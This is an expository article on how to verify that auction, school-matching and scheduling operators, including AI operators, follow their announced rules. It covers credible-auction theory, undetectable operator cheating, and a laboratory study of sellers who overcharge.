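# Verifying that an AI-run allocation system followed its stated rules

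## Auctions, matching and scheduling run by an AI operator

An allocation system is a procedure for dividing scarce things, such as mobile-phone frequencies, school places or time on a shared computer, among people who want them. Participants submit reports, which may be bids, ranked lists or requests. An operator, which may be a person, a firm, a program or an AI model, collects the reports and computes who gets what. The mechanism is the announced rule that turns the reports into an allocation and, where there is money, into payments. Verifying the system means checking that the operator applied the announced mechanism. This would be routine if everyone could see the reports, but usually only the operator can.

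Much depends on these systems. Auctions set electricity prices and distribute emission allowances and government bonds, according to *The quest for the perfect auction* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020), and one auction format raised more than 120 billion dollars for the US telecoms regulator between 1994 and 2014. *Credibility in School Choice* (Sirguiado and Xie, 2026) cites a count that found 60% of countries with more than two million residents use at least one centralised system to assign students.

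### Three auctions with the same two bidders

Suppose a seller has one object and two people want it. It is worth 5 to Dov and 10 to Ella, and each knows only their own value.

In a first-price auction, both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays what she bid. Ella will not bid her full value of 10, because she would gain nothing by winning. A lower bid leaves her more if she wins but makes winning less likely, so her best bid depends on what she believes about Dov. Suppose each thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and Ella expects Dov to bid half of his. A bid of *b*, up to 5, then beats Dov with probability *b*/5, so her expected gain is (10 − *b*) × *b*/5, which is largest at *b* = 5. The same calculation gives Dov a best bid of 2.5, so Ella wins and pays 5.

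In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins but pays the other's bid. Ella can bid the full 10 that the object is worth to her, and if Dov bids 5, she pays 5. Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so bidding lower can't save her money. A bid of 7 would bring the same result, and a bid of 4 would lose her an object she could have had at a gain of 5. Dov has no reason to bid above his value either. If he bid 12, he would win but pay 10 for something worth 5 to him.

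In an ascending, or English, auction, the price climbs until one bidder remains. If Dov, the last other bidder, quits at 5, Ella gets the object at about that price. When bidders' values are private and do not depend on each other, a bidder can do no better than stay in until the price reaches her value. Rosato (2026) notes in *Dropout Disclosure in English Auctions with Loss-Averse Bidders* that the outcome then matches that of a second-price auction.

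Ella pays 5 in all three auctions partly by luck. If Dov's value had been 8, she would still have paid 5 in the first-price auction but 8 in the other two. But William Vickrey, who founded auction theory in the early 1960s, showed that the best-known formats bring the seller the same expected revenue when bidders are rational and risk-neutral and have purely private values.

Sellers often add a reserve price, the lowest price at which they will sell. With a reserve of 7, Ella has to bid at least 7 in the first-price auction. In the second-price auction she pays 7, because the price is now the higher of the reserve and the second bid. The ascending auction opens at 7, and Dov never enters. With a reserve of 12, the seller keeps the object.

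Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Second-price and ascending auctions have this property, unlike first-price auctions. Strategy-proofness spares participants a lot of guesswork, but it assumes that the operator follows the stated rules. If Ella bids 10 in a second-price auction and the next-highest bid is 5, she owes 5, but her bid reveals to the operator that she would have paid up to 10.

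### Four ways to fill three school places

Matching mechanisms assign people to places without using prices. Suppose three students, Ana, Ben and Cara, apply to three schools, Oak, Elm and Ash, with one seat each. Ana ranks Elm first, then Oak, then Ash. Ben and Cara both rank Oak first, then Elm, then Ash. The district sets each school's priority order in advance: Ana, Cara, Ben at Oak; Ben, Ana, Cara at Elm; and Ana, Ben, Cara at Ash. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) describes Boston's system in detail. Priority there came from things like having a sibling at the school or living within walking distance, and a random lottery number broke ties.

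Serial dictatorship does not use the schools' priorities. The district puts the students in an order, usually by lottery, and each in turn takes the place they like most among those left. If the order is Cara, Ben, Ana, then Cara takes Oak, Ben takes Elm and Ana is left with Ash.

Immediate acceptance, better known as the Boston rule, processes all first choices before any second choices, and every acceptance is final. Ana is the only one to put Elm first, so she gets it. Ben and Cara both put Oak first, and Cara gets it because she has higher priority there. Ben's second choice, Elm, is already taken, so he ends up at Ash, even though he had the highest priority at Elm.

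Deferred acceptance starts the same way but makes every acceptance provisional. After the first round, Ana holds Elm and Cara holds Oak. Ben, rejected at Oak, applies to Elm, where he outranks Ana and takes her seat. Ana then applies to Oak, where she outranks Cara and takes the seat. Cara applies to Elm, where Ben outranks her, and then to Ash, which accepts her. Everyone now has a place, so the provisional places become final, with Ana at Oak, Ben at Elm and Cara at Ash.

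Top trading cycles lets students trade their high priorities. The district draws an arrow from each student to their favourite school, and from each school to the student with the highest priority there. Ana's arrow goes to Elm, Elm's to Ben, Ben's to Oak, and Oak's back to Ana. These arrows form a loop, and every student in a loop gets the school they point to, so Ana gets Elm and Ben gets Oak. The district then removes those students and schools and redraws the arrows, and Cara gets Ash.

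| Rule | Ana | Ben | Cara | Always stable? | Strategy-proof for students? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship (order Cara, Ben, Ana) | Ash | Elm | Oak | no | yes |
| Immediate acceptance (Boston) | Elm | Ash | Oak | no | no |
| Deferred acceptance | Oak | Elm | Ash | yes | yes |
| Top trading cycles | Elm | Oak | Ash | no | yes |

A matching is stable if every student prefers her place to having none, and no student prefers another school that has a free seat or has admitted someone with lower priority there. Under deferred acceptance, Cara would rather be at Oak, but Ana has higher priority there. Under top trading cycles, Ben gets a place at Oak despite having lower priority there than Cara, so the matching is not stable. The table also shows a drawback of stability, since Ana and Ben would both prefer to swap the places that deferred acceptance gives them, as top trading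 cycles does.

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, explain why some rules are strategy-proof by describing the mechanism in two steps. The other participants' reports determine a menu of results open to you, and you get the result you ranked highest on that menu. Under deferred acceptance, the lists from Ana and Cara leave Ben a menu of Elm and Ash, and his honest list gets him Elm. Under the Boston rule, his honest list gets him Ash, and he could have had Elm only by pretending it was his first choice.

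In laboratory studies of deferred acceptance, between 30% and 70% of human subjects reported their preferences truthfully, according to the review in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026). Some of the others did not see that honesty was their best strategy, and some did not trust the mechanism.

The four rules give different results here because the schools rank the students differently. *Structural Complexities of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) points out that if every school used the same order, and serial dictatorship used it too, then serial dictatorship, top trading cycles and every stable mechanism would give the same result. An operator could then swap one of these for another without changing who is assigned to which school.

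Scheduling mechanisms allocate time. Under first-come-first-served, the operator takes requests in order of arrival, so the only input that affects the order is each request's time stamp, which the operator often records itself. Under priority scheduling, the operator sorts requests into classes, such as urgent and routine, and serves the higher class first, usually by order of arrival within each class. This gives people a reason to call their case urgent, so someone has to check their claims.

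### What a participant gets to see

A participant's observation consists of her own messages with the operator and whatever part of the result the operator shows her. It usually contains little information. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) describes art and wine sales in which the auctioneer reveals the final price but hides the winner's name, and many bids come in by telephone or online. The national programme that matches American doctors to hospitals publishes only aggregate statistics, which don't identify individual doctors or hospitals. Akbarpour and Li also quote a trade newsletter's complaint that in online advertising, neither the website selling the space nor the advertiser buying it can see all the data on the sale. To Sirguiado and Xie's knowledge, most school systems come closer to telling each student only her own assignment than to publishing the whole list.

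Under serial dictatorship, Ana gets the same letter offering her a place at Ash whether the lottery put her last or an official moved Cara to the front as a favour. Similarly, if the district announced deferred acceptance but ran top trading cycles, Cara's letter would not change, and Ana and Ben would have no reason to ask questions because each would have a first choice. Akbarpour and Li call a departure from the stated rules a safe deviation when every participant could have seen the same result if the rules had been followed.

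Digital platforms can run auctions without announcing a rule at all. *Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) argues that people now take part in auctions without knowing it, when a platform collects what they type and later uses it to set a price or ration a product. They do not know the rule, and the company may change its algorithm between collecting the data and computing the allocation. Little can be verified in that case because verification needs a stated rule, and getting an operator to state one can be harder than checking that the operator followed it.

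### Three questions that people run together

A parent who says that the school lottery was unfair may mean several things, and each calls for different evidence.

An operator may fail to follow its stated rule, even if the rule itself is good. Sirguiado and Xie report that in 2015, officials in Washington, D.C., approved seven requests from politically connected families to bypass the public-school lottery, and that in 2017, the new head of the school system bypassed the process for a daughter.

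She may mean that the rule is a bad one. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues assembled evidence that Boston's school assignment rule was. In its own school guide, the city suggested that parents consider less popular schools for a better chance of their "first choice". In 2001–02, 151 families ranked the sought-after Lyndon elementary school first and 45 ranked it second. Those 45 wasted their second choice, because first choices alone filled the school. In July 2005 the School Committee voted to replace the rule with deferred acceptance. The case against the old rule rested on what happened when the city applied it as written, so a proof that the city had done so would not have helped any of these families.

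Or she may mean that the inputs were false. If a family gains walking-distance priority by giving a false address, an operator that applies the rule correctly will give the place to the wrong child. A borderline case occurred in Gothenburg, Sweden, in 2020, when a new computerised system miscalculated the distances between homes and schools and got nearly 450 assignments wrong. The operator broke the rule if the rule includes how to measure distance, but followed it on bad data if distance is an input. To be useful, a stated rule therefore has to specify which values are inputs and which the operator must compute.

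Verification checks only whether the operator followed the stated rule, so it can succeed completely even when the rule is foolish and the inputs are lies.

### Where AI comes in

A lot of recent research studies AI as a participant. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Eisenstein (2026) has software agents bid against each other for the steps of a task, under first-price and second-price rules among others. Hoshino and colleagues had language models submit ranked lists and found them markedly more truthful than human subjects under deferred acceptance. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models negotiated over employees' belongings. An AI operator instead does the job of the auctioneer or the school district, and it can come to hold that role in three ways.

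A model can operate fixed code. In factory scheduling, for example, a language model turns a written description of the problem into a formal one, and a standard solver, a conventional optimisation program, computes the schedule. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) lists several systems that work this way. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) tested how well general-purpose models write the scripts for the solver. With a single direct request, 14.8% of the scripts ran correctly as generated. When several agents worked together and consulted the solver's documentation, 59.3% did, and 80.6% did on the four simpler problems. A script that runs smoothly but encodes a slightly different rule is worse than one that crashes, because somebody notices a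 crash. But the script is a fixed text, so an auditor who obtains it can read it and run it again.

A model can also supply a score that the rule uses. Google's *About Ad Rank* explains that Google orders the ads beside its search results by a number that combines the advertiser's bid with, among other things, the ad's quality, including how likely people are to click on it. Meta's *Bidding overview* describes a similar calculation, which combines the advertiser's bid with the probability of getting the result the advertiser wants. In the simplest version, the operator multiplies the bid by the predicted probability. An advertiser who bids $2 a click with a predicted click rate of 5% scores 0.10 and beats a rival who bids $3 with a predicted rate of 2% and scores 0.06. Anyone can check the multiplication and the ranking, but the predicted rates come from a model that neither advertiser can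 inspect, and Google recalculates its scores for every search. An operator could therefore favour an advertiser by altering a prediction without changing the rule.

Finally, a model can apply a rule written in ordinary language. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, used ChatGPT to help choose which National Endowment for the Humanities grants to cancel. A staff member ran hundreds of grant descriptions through it with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). According to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*, he later testified that he had not defined the term for the model and did not know how the model interpreted it. The descriptions were abbreviated spreadsheet entries, according to the court's opinion (quoted by Techdirt, 2026), and he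 combined the model's answers with recommendations from the agency's staff. The administration cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* that ChatGPT had flagged one of them, for a museum's heating and cooling system, as DEI.

In May 2026 a federal judge held the cancellations unconstitutional and found that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. The judge rejected this argument and called the model the government's "chosen instrument" (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). The ruling rested on the Constitution and on DOGE's powers, so the judge did not need to decide whether the model had applied the question correctly. That would have been hard to decide, because the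 question included the words "at all" and didn't define its key term, so someone could defend either answer about the museum's heating.

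## Credibility: when the auctioneer gains by secretly breaking the rules

In a second-price auction, the operator learns what the winner would have paid before setting the price, and can use that knowledge to overcharge. William Vickrey pointed out this danger in 1961, in the paper that introduced the format. He called the first-price auction "automatically self-policing" but expected the second-price auction to need special arrangements to constrain the auctioneer. Akbarpour and Li repeat the confession of a Connecticut auctioneer who had no such arrangements. When an elderly customer mailed in some high bids, the auctioneer charged him his full bid on every lot, even where the next bid was much lower. The customer had no way to notice, because an honest sale could have produced the same invoice.

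Akbarpour and Li wanted to know which auctions an operator would run honestly even when no bidder could catch it cheating.

### The auctioneer on the telephone

In their model, the operator talks to one bidder at a time, as if by telephone, and no bidder hears another's call. On each call, the operator gives the bidder a message that the rules allow at some point in the auction, such as "the price is now 6", and lists the replies it will accept. She picks one. The operator can make as many calls as it likes, in any order, before it chooses a result.

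The rules specify whom to call, in what order, what to tell them and which result to choose at the end. An operator can break them at the last step by naming a wrong price, or along the way, for example by telling Ella that the price has reached 7 when everyone else has already dropped out. Akbarpour and Li give the example of a broker who is supposed to pass a seller's asking price on to a buyer for a 10% commission. The broker can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference.

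Each bidder's observation is her own calls, in order, whether she won, and what she paid. It leaves out what the others paid and the time of each call, so the operator can wait to call Ella until it has heard from Dov without her noticing. After a sealed second-price auction, Ella's observation might be that she bid 10, won and paid 9. An innocent explanation is a set of values for the other bidders that would have produced the same observation under an honest operator. Here, a value of 9 for Dov would be enough.

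To state this exactly, write *v* for the list of everyone's values and *o*ᵢ(*d*, *v*) for what bidder *i* observes when the operator follows plan *d* and the bidders use the strategies expected of them. Let *r* be the plan of following the rules. A plan *d* is a safe deviation if, for every list *v* and every bidder *i*, there are values *w*₋ᵢ for the other bidders such that

*o*ᵢ(*d*, (*v*ᵢ, *v*₋ᵢ)) = *o*ᵢ(*r*, (*v*ᵢ, *w*₋ᵢ)).

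The explanations for different bidders don't have to agree with each other. The explanation for Ella can require Dov to have bid 9, even though Dov knows he bid 5. But the condition has to hold for every possible list of values, so the operator runs no risk of detection. An operator willing to take a small risk would have more ways to cheat than the definition covers.

An auction is credible if following the rules earns the operator at least as much, on average over the bidders' values, as any safe deviation. A credible auction can therefore still allow a lot of undetectable cheating, as long as none of it raises the operator's average revenue. Akbarpour and Li also give a version that doesn't use averages, so it needs no assumptions about what the operator believes. An auction is prior-free credible if every safe deviation that raises revenue in one case lowers it in another.

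### Charging 9 instead of 5

Dov's value is again 5 and Ella's is 10, and both bid honestly in a second-price auction. Ella should pay 5, but the operator charges her 9. Dov sees that he lost and owes nothing, as he would have in an honest auction, and Ella assumes that someone bid 9. The operator could even charge her the full 10, since she might have won a tie. It can pretend that Dov bid more than he did or enter a fake bid under an invented participant's name, and Ella sees the same thing either way.

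To find how much this is worth on average, suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best reserve price is then 1/2, because a seller who offers one such buyer a price *p* makes a sale with probability 1 − *p*, and the expected revenue *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 1/2.

With probability 1/4, both values fall below the reserve and nobody buys. With probability 1/2, exactly one value is above it, and that bidder pays the reserve of 1/2. With probability 1/4, both are above it, and the winner pays the lower value, which averages 2/3. An auctioneer who follows the rules therefore earns an average of 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12, or about 0.42.

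If the operator charges every winner her full bid, a lone bidder above the reserve pays 3/4 on average, and the higher of two pays 5/6 on average. Revenue is then 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 5/6 = 7/12, or about 0.58, which is 40% more than the operator would earn by following the rules, and no bidder can see the cheating.

The operator earns the extra money only while bidders believe the announcement. If they expect to pay their full bids, they are effectively in a first-price auction and will bid less. A bidder with value *v* then does best to bid *v*/2 + 1/(8*v*), so a bidder with a value of 0.8 offers about 0.56, and average revenue falls back to 5/12. In the long run the operator gains nothing from being able to cheat, but bidders lose the main attraction of the second-price auction, its strategy-proofness.

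### Why the first-price auction polices itself

In the first-price auction of the earlier example, Ella bid 5 and Dov bid 2.5. Ella knows that she will pay 5 if she wins, so a bill for 5.01 would show her that the operator broke the rules. The operator could break the rules without being detected by selling to Dov for 2.5 and letting Ella think that someone outbid her, or by keeping the object and telling both of them that they lost, but either choice would bring in less than 5. The most it can collect without being detected is the highest bid, which it already receives by following the rules.

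The argument holds only if all bidders know the reserve price in advance. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that the first-price auction stops being credible when the seller's cost is private and the reserve depends on it.

It also needs the sale to end once the bids are in. Sornwanee points out that Ella's bid reveals her value. Everyone in her position bids half their value, so an operator that receives a bid of 5 can infer a value of 10. Suppose it tells her that she lost, then returns later under another name with a final offer of 9.90. Ella accepts, because she would rather gain 0.10 than nothing. Akbarpour and Li rule this out by assuming that an operator who promises a first-price auction must conclude it after collecting the bids. That assumption seems reasonable for a government selling radio frequencies, but less so for an online platform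 that can approach the same customer again.

### Why the ascending auction does too

An ascending auction over the telephone looks easy to rig, because the operator can always claim that somebody else is still bidding. Auction houses call these invented offers chandelier bids, because auctioneers used to pretend that they came from the light fittings. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) reports that Christie's conditions of sale in New York still allow the auctioneer to move the bidding backwards or forwards.

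The two bidders again have values between 0 and 1, and the reserve is 1/2. Dov quits when the price reaches 0.6, so the rules give Ella the object at that price. The operator could instead pretend that Dov is still in and ask her for 0.7. But it knows only that her value is between 0.6 and 1, so the chance that she accepts is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. If she refuses, the operator has to keep the object, because under honest rules a bidder who quits never wins. Asking for 0.7 therefore earns 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 on average, less than the 0.6 it would get by following the rules. Any other price above 0.6 also earns less on average, because *p*(1 − *p*) falls as *p* rises above 1/2.

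By the same calculation, the operator gains by making up bids when the reserve is too low. Suppose there is no reserve and Dov quits at 0.3. Ella's value is then between 0.3 and 1, so asking her for 0.5 earns 0.5 × 0.5/0.7, or about 0.36, on average, which is more than 0.3. The operator will therefore make up bids until the price reaches 0.5, where the reserve should have been. An ascending auction is credible only if its reserve is already the one the operator would choose.

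This may explain why fake bids are common on sites that use ascending auctions. Komo and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 10% of bidders on eBay Motors are shills, meaning fake bidders working for the seller. They also quote a user's complaint about sellers who start an item at one cent to attract attention and then bring in a shill to protect their margin. Such sellers deliberately set the reserve too low. Art auctions depart from the model in another way. If one person's interest in a painting is a sign that others value it too, the operator learns something about the remaining bidders from a high bid, and the calculation above no longer holds.

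The operator's ignorance of bidders' values matters just as much. If it knew that Ella's value was 0.9, it would push the price to just below that. Komo and colleagues looked for auctions that resist fake bids even from a seller who knows every bidder's value. Among revenue-maximising auctions with public bidding, they found that only the descending, or Dutch, auction does. The price falls until somebody claims the object, so a fake bid ends the auction at once and leaves the object unsold. The Dutch auction is also credible, which is a different property because it also covers lies about what real bidders have done. Once Ella claims the object, the operator can only sell it to her at the price it has just quoted.

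### The trilemma

Akbarpour and Li's main result is that no optimal auction in which only the winner pays can be all three of static, strategy-proof and credible, although such an auction can have any two of these properties. An auction is optimal if it has the highest expected revenue of any auction in which bidders act in their own interest and can stay out at no cost. It is static if each bidder acts exactly once, without knowing what the others have done.

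The theorem assumes a single object, at least two bidders, and an operator who wants revenue and has no use for the object. The bidders' values are private, independent and drawn from the same distribution. This distribution must be regular, meaning that the virtual value, *v* − (1 − *F*(*v*))/*f*(*v*), rises with *v*, where *F*(*v*) is the probability of a value below *v* and *f*(*v*) is the density at *v*. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the virtual value is 2*v* − 1, which is zero at *v* = 1/2, so the revenue-maximizing reserve is 1/2.

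| Format, with optimal reserve | Static? | Strategy-proof? | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |
| Descending (Dutch) | no | no | yes |

Each of the first three formats is also the only one with its pair of properties. For instance, a sealed-bid auction that the operator has no reason to rig must be a first-price auction, which involves guesswork for bidders.

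The second-price auction's place in the table follows from older work. A static, strategy-proof auction can't be credible. If the price Ella pays on winning depended on her own bid, she would have a reason to bid below her true value, so the price has to come from the other bids. The operator has all of those bids before it names a price and Ella sees none of them, so it can charge her the most she could have owed with her bid. A fixed price would prevent this, but it does not maximise revenue when there are several bidders.

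When all values come from the same regular distribution, an optimal auction that is static and credible must be a first-price auction, except perhaps for combinations of values that have probability zero. Suppose that Ella's bid could win at two different prices, depending on what the others bid. Whenever she should pay the lower price, the operator can safely charge her the higher one. In a credible auction, her bid alone must therefore determine what she pays if she wins. Optimality also requires the bidder with the highest value to win, and that bidder makes the highest bid.

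In a strategy-proof auction with several bidders, the winner's price has to depend on the other bids, so a credible auction must settle that price before the operator learns too much about the winner. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) illustrates this with three bidders whose values are 100, 10 and 1. To apply the second-price rule, the operator privately asks bidders whether their values are at least some number. If it starts at 100 and works down, the first yes reveals the winner's value while the price is still unknown. The operator can then continue down to 10, find the correct price, and charge 100 anyway. If it starts at the bottom and works up, it finds the price of 10 knowing only that the winner's value is higher. With a suitable order of questions, and provided the operator has to sell, the rising version is prior-free credible.

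Akbarpour and Li prove more generally that, at any point in a credible, strategy-proof optimal auction, a bidder must give the same answer for every value with which she could still win, unless she is facing a final offer. In practice, the operator can therefore only ask whether she will continue at the next price, so the auction must be ascending. The proof assumes discrete values and a fixed order for breaking ties, and it excludes needlessly long ways of making a simple offer.

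The optimal ascending auction is credible, which can be proved by contradiction. Suppose the operator had a profitable safe deviation. Each bidder's best strategy would still be to stay in until the price reached her value, so the operator could openly announce the deviation as its new rule and bidders would behave exactly as before. The new auction would then earn more than the optimal one, which is impossible, so no such deviation exists.

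Preventing this cheating can reduce bidders' privacy. A rising auction shows the operator how little the losers were willing to pay, which it might use against them in a later sale. Nakamura and Okamoto prove that, with at least three bidders and three possible values, no procedure of fixed private questions for the second-price rule can both hide differences among losing values below the price and be prior-free credible. Suppose that two bidders have the highest possible value. The price is then at its maximum, so a third bidder's lower value doesn't affect it and must stay hidden. The operator can't rule this case out when it asks its first revealing question, so to protect the bidder it asks, it can only ask whether her value is the highest possible. If she says yes, the operator knows exactly how much she would pay before it knows the price. In the falling version, with three bidders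 and values spread evenly from 0 to 100, cheating raises the average price from about 50 to about 75.

### Unequal bidders, losers who pay and several objects

Bidders often differ in ways the operator knows about. Suppose a small firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a large firm's anywhere between 0 and 2. The optimal auction ranks bids by virtual value, which is 2*v* − 1 for the small firm and 2*v* − 2 for the large one, so the large firm has to bid 0.5 more than the small firm to win. Akbarpour and Li show that an ascending auction with such handicaps is credible, and that under some technical conditions it is again the only credible, strategy-proof optimal auction.

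This is surprising, because the operator must sometimes turn down the higher bid. Suppose the small firm has bid 0.8 and the large firm's last bid was 1.2. Under the rules, the operator must now ask the large firm for 1.3. It could instead sell to the large firm at 1.2, and the small firm would think it had lost fairly. But the large firm will accept 1.3 with probability 0.7/0.8, and if it refuses, the operator can still sell to the small firm for 0.8. Following the rule therefore brings in, on average, at least 1.3 × 0.875 + 0.8 × 0.125, or about 1.24, which is more than the 1.2 from breaking it.

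More static auctions are credible if losers can pay too. In what Akbarpour and Li call a twin-bid auction, each bidder chooses two amounts, one she will pay if she wins and one she will pay if she loses. The bidder with the largest difference between the two wins the object. First-price auctions with an entry fee are twin-bid auctions, as are all-pay auctions, in which every bidder pays her bid. Even without assuming optimality, symmetry or regularity, twin-bid auctions are essentially the only static credible auctions, as long as no bidder can be certain of winning before the others have bid. Apart from degenerate cases, none of them is strategy-proof. Few important auctions charge the losers, so the first-price auction is the one that matters in practice.

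The conflict also appears when there is more than one thing to sell. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which software agents buy shares of computing capacity that pass through common bottlenecks. It proves that no static sealed-bid mechanism in these markets is revenue-optimal, strategy-proof and credible when agents compete for the same capacity. The paper also computes what an operator could gain in a set of example markets. The price change used in the proof brought in less than 0.02% of the total value that the market created, and inserting fake agents brought in 0.9% to 2.2%. An impossibility theorem establishes only that some profitable deviation exists, not how profitable it is. The deviations tested in these markets produced small gains, while overcharging in the two-bidder auction above raised revenue by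 40%.

### When bidders talk, and when auctions repeat

The definition of a safe deviation assumes that bidders don't share what they saw, so the operator can tell each one a different story. Akbarpour and Li also consider dividing the bidders into groups whose members share everything they saw, which means the operator needs one consistent story for each group. More sharing never makes an auction less credible, but the second-price auction becomes credible only when all the bidders are in a single group. If Ella and Dov tell each other that they bid 10 and 5, the operator can still claim that a third bidder, outside their group, bid 9. If the bidders don't know how many of them there are, the operator can invent the third bidder.

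Bidders have reasons not to discuss their bids with each other. A mobile-phone company doesn't want its rivals to know how much it values a frequency band. After spectrum auctions in Ireland, the Netherlands, Austria and Switzerland, the auctioneers kept the losing bids secret. Many procurement auctions forbid bidders to confer, to prevent collusion. In online auctions, bidders often don't know who the other bidders are.

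Publishing only the final price does not solve the problem, since each loser can suppose that another loser set it. Also naming the bidder who set the price would help, because that bidder can object if the number is wrong. Nakamura and Okamoto show that if every bidder is sure to receive the same announcement of the price and name, the auction can be credible while the lower bids stay hidden. However, the announcement reveals the runner-up's value to everyone.

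The theory also assumes that the operator wants revenue. Vickrey suggested handing the auction to someone with no stake in the result. But running an auction takes effort, and the usual way to reward that effort is a share of the proceeds. In 2020, Christie's and Sotheby's took 25% of the price at the lower end and 13.5% at the top.

An operator with other aims can be worse than one who only wants revenue. Suppose that the operator of the first-price auction is Dov's cousin and sells him the object for 2.5, although Ella bid 5. Each bidder's result has an innocent explanation, since Dov could have made the highest bid and Ella could have been outbid. The first-price format protects Ella only from paying more than her bid, although it is said to be self-enforcing. Her protection against losing to a lower bid is the operator's wish to earn the extra 2.5.

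If auctions repeat, reputation may help, but only if somebody eventually notices the cheating. In *Learning against Non-credible Auctions*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2023) show how a bidder could learn of it. In their model, the seller claims to run second-price auctions but charges a fixed blend of the winner's own bid and the best competing bid. Suppose Ella bids 10 every time and knows that the best competing bid is spread evenly between 0 and 10. Under the stated rules, she would pay 5 on average. If she pays 7.50 on average, the seller is adding half of the gap between the best competing bid and her own.

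It is harder for a bidder to learn how honest the seller is if she doesn't know how the others bid, since high prices could then mean strong rivals or a dishonest seller. Wang and colleagues measure how much profit she loses compared with a bidder who knew everything from the start. If she knows her rivals' bidding habits, this loss grows very slowly, at most with the square of the logarithm of the number of auctions. If she knows neither their habits nor the seller's honesty and sees only her own results, it grows with the two-thirds power, so she loses about a hundred times as much over a thousand times as many auctions. The model also makes her task easier by assuming that the seller cheats at a constant rate. A seller that overcharged only occasionally, on the largest lots, would be harder to catch.

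Advertising auctions happen often enough for such statistics to be useful, but a country may sell a given band of frequencies only once in many years. For these rare sales, cryptography offers another way to avoid the trilemma. In *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020), bidders lock in their bids before anyone reveals a bid.

### A laboratory test

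Theory predicts that an operator free to cheat in a second-price auction will charge the winner their full bid, and that bidders will foresee this and bid as in a first-price auction. Dianat and Freer (2023), in *Credibility in second-price auctions*, tested this prediction with 285 people at the University of East Anglia. Participants played ten rounds in groups of one seller and two buyers. Everyone kept the same role, but the groups were anonymous and changed at random, so no seller could build a reputation. In each round, the buyers drew private values between 0 and 100 tokens (20 tokens were worth one pound) and submitted sealed bids, and the seller kept the revenue.

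One group of participants played a first-price auction and another played an honest second-price auction. The experimenters' software applied the rules in both. In the third version, everyone read the second-price rules, but the seller then saw both bids and could choose either buyer as the winner and charge any price up to that buyer's bid. All participants knew the seller could do this, but only the seller and the winner learned the price.

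Most of the 48 sellers who could cheat did, but seldom as much as they could have. They picked the higher bidder 99% of the time. Three never overcharged, 22 sometimes did and 23 always did. Only six took the winner's full bid in every round. Sellers charged the correct price in 20% of the auctions and, on average, took 60% of the gap between the two bids. Each additional ten tokens in the gap made cheating about four percentage points more likely.

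| | Honest second-price | Second-price, seller can cheat | First-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted bid, as a share of value | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Estimated bid, as a share of value | 1.01 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Predicted revenue (tokens) | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Average revenue (tokens) | 36 | 53 | 50 |

Buyers reacted to the risk of cheating, but their bids did not fall to first-price levels. The difference of 0.09 was statistically significant and remained when Dianat and Freer looked only at the last five rounds, so inexperience probably does not fully explain it.

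Some of the difference may have been a sensible response to sellers who took less than they could have. If a seller always takes a share *s* of the gap, and values are spread evenly, the best bid for a buyer who doesn't mind risk is *v*/(1 + *s*). At the average share of 60%, this is about 0.63 of her value. Actual bids were about 0.2 higher than that, but bids in the first-price auction were also 0.24 above the prediction, and experimenters have often seen such overbidding. So the buyers may have judged the sellers fairly well and still bid too much.

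Overbidding also made cheating profitable. Sellers who could cheat earned 53 tokens a round, almost 50% more than sellers in the honest second-price auction. They earned slightly more than sellers in the first-price auction, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in the later rounds.

Dianat and Freer suspected that many sellers disliked breaking a rule, so they ran the third version again with 72 new participants and left the second-price rules out of the instructions. Sellers had the same choices as before but no longer had a rule to break. They took 27 percentage points more of the gap, and bids fell to 0.75 of value, about the same as in the first-price auction. The earlier sellers had held back because a rule was announced, even though no buyer could check whether they followed it. That restraint came from human sellers, and a pricing program built only to maximise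 revenue would have taken the whole gap every time.

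## Credibility with private costs, side deals, platforms and queues

The first-price auction is self-enforcing only if every bidder knows the reserve price before the sale. Often only the seller knows what the reserve should be, because it depends on the seller's cost, which is what the seller gives up by selling the object. For example, a homeowner may be happy to stay in the house, and an online seller may have another buyer offline. In informal sales like these, the seller or a broker often deals with each buyer privately.

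### A reserve price that only the seller knows

Banchio and colleagues use a small example to explain what goes wrong. Two buyers, Ella and Dov, each value the object at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. If the cost is 0.7, the best reserve is 2. At that price, a single buyer brings a profit of 1.3 half the time, or 0.65 on average, while a price of 1 would bring 0.3. If the cost is 0, a reserve of 1 is as good as any other.

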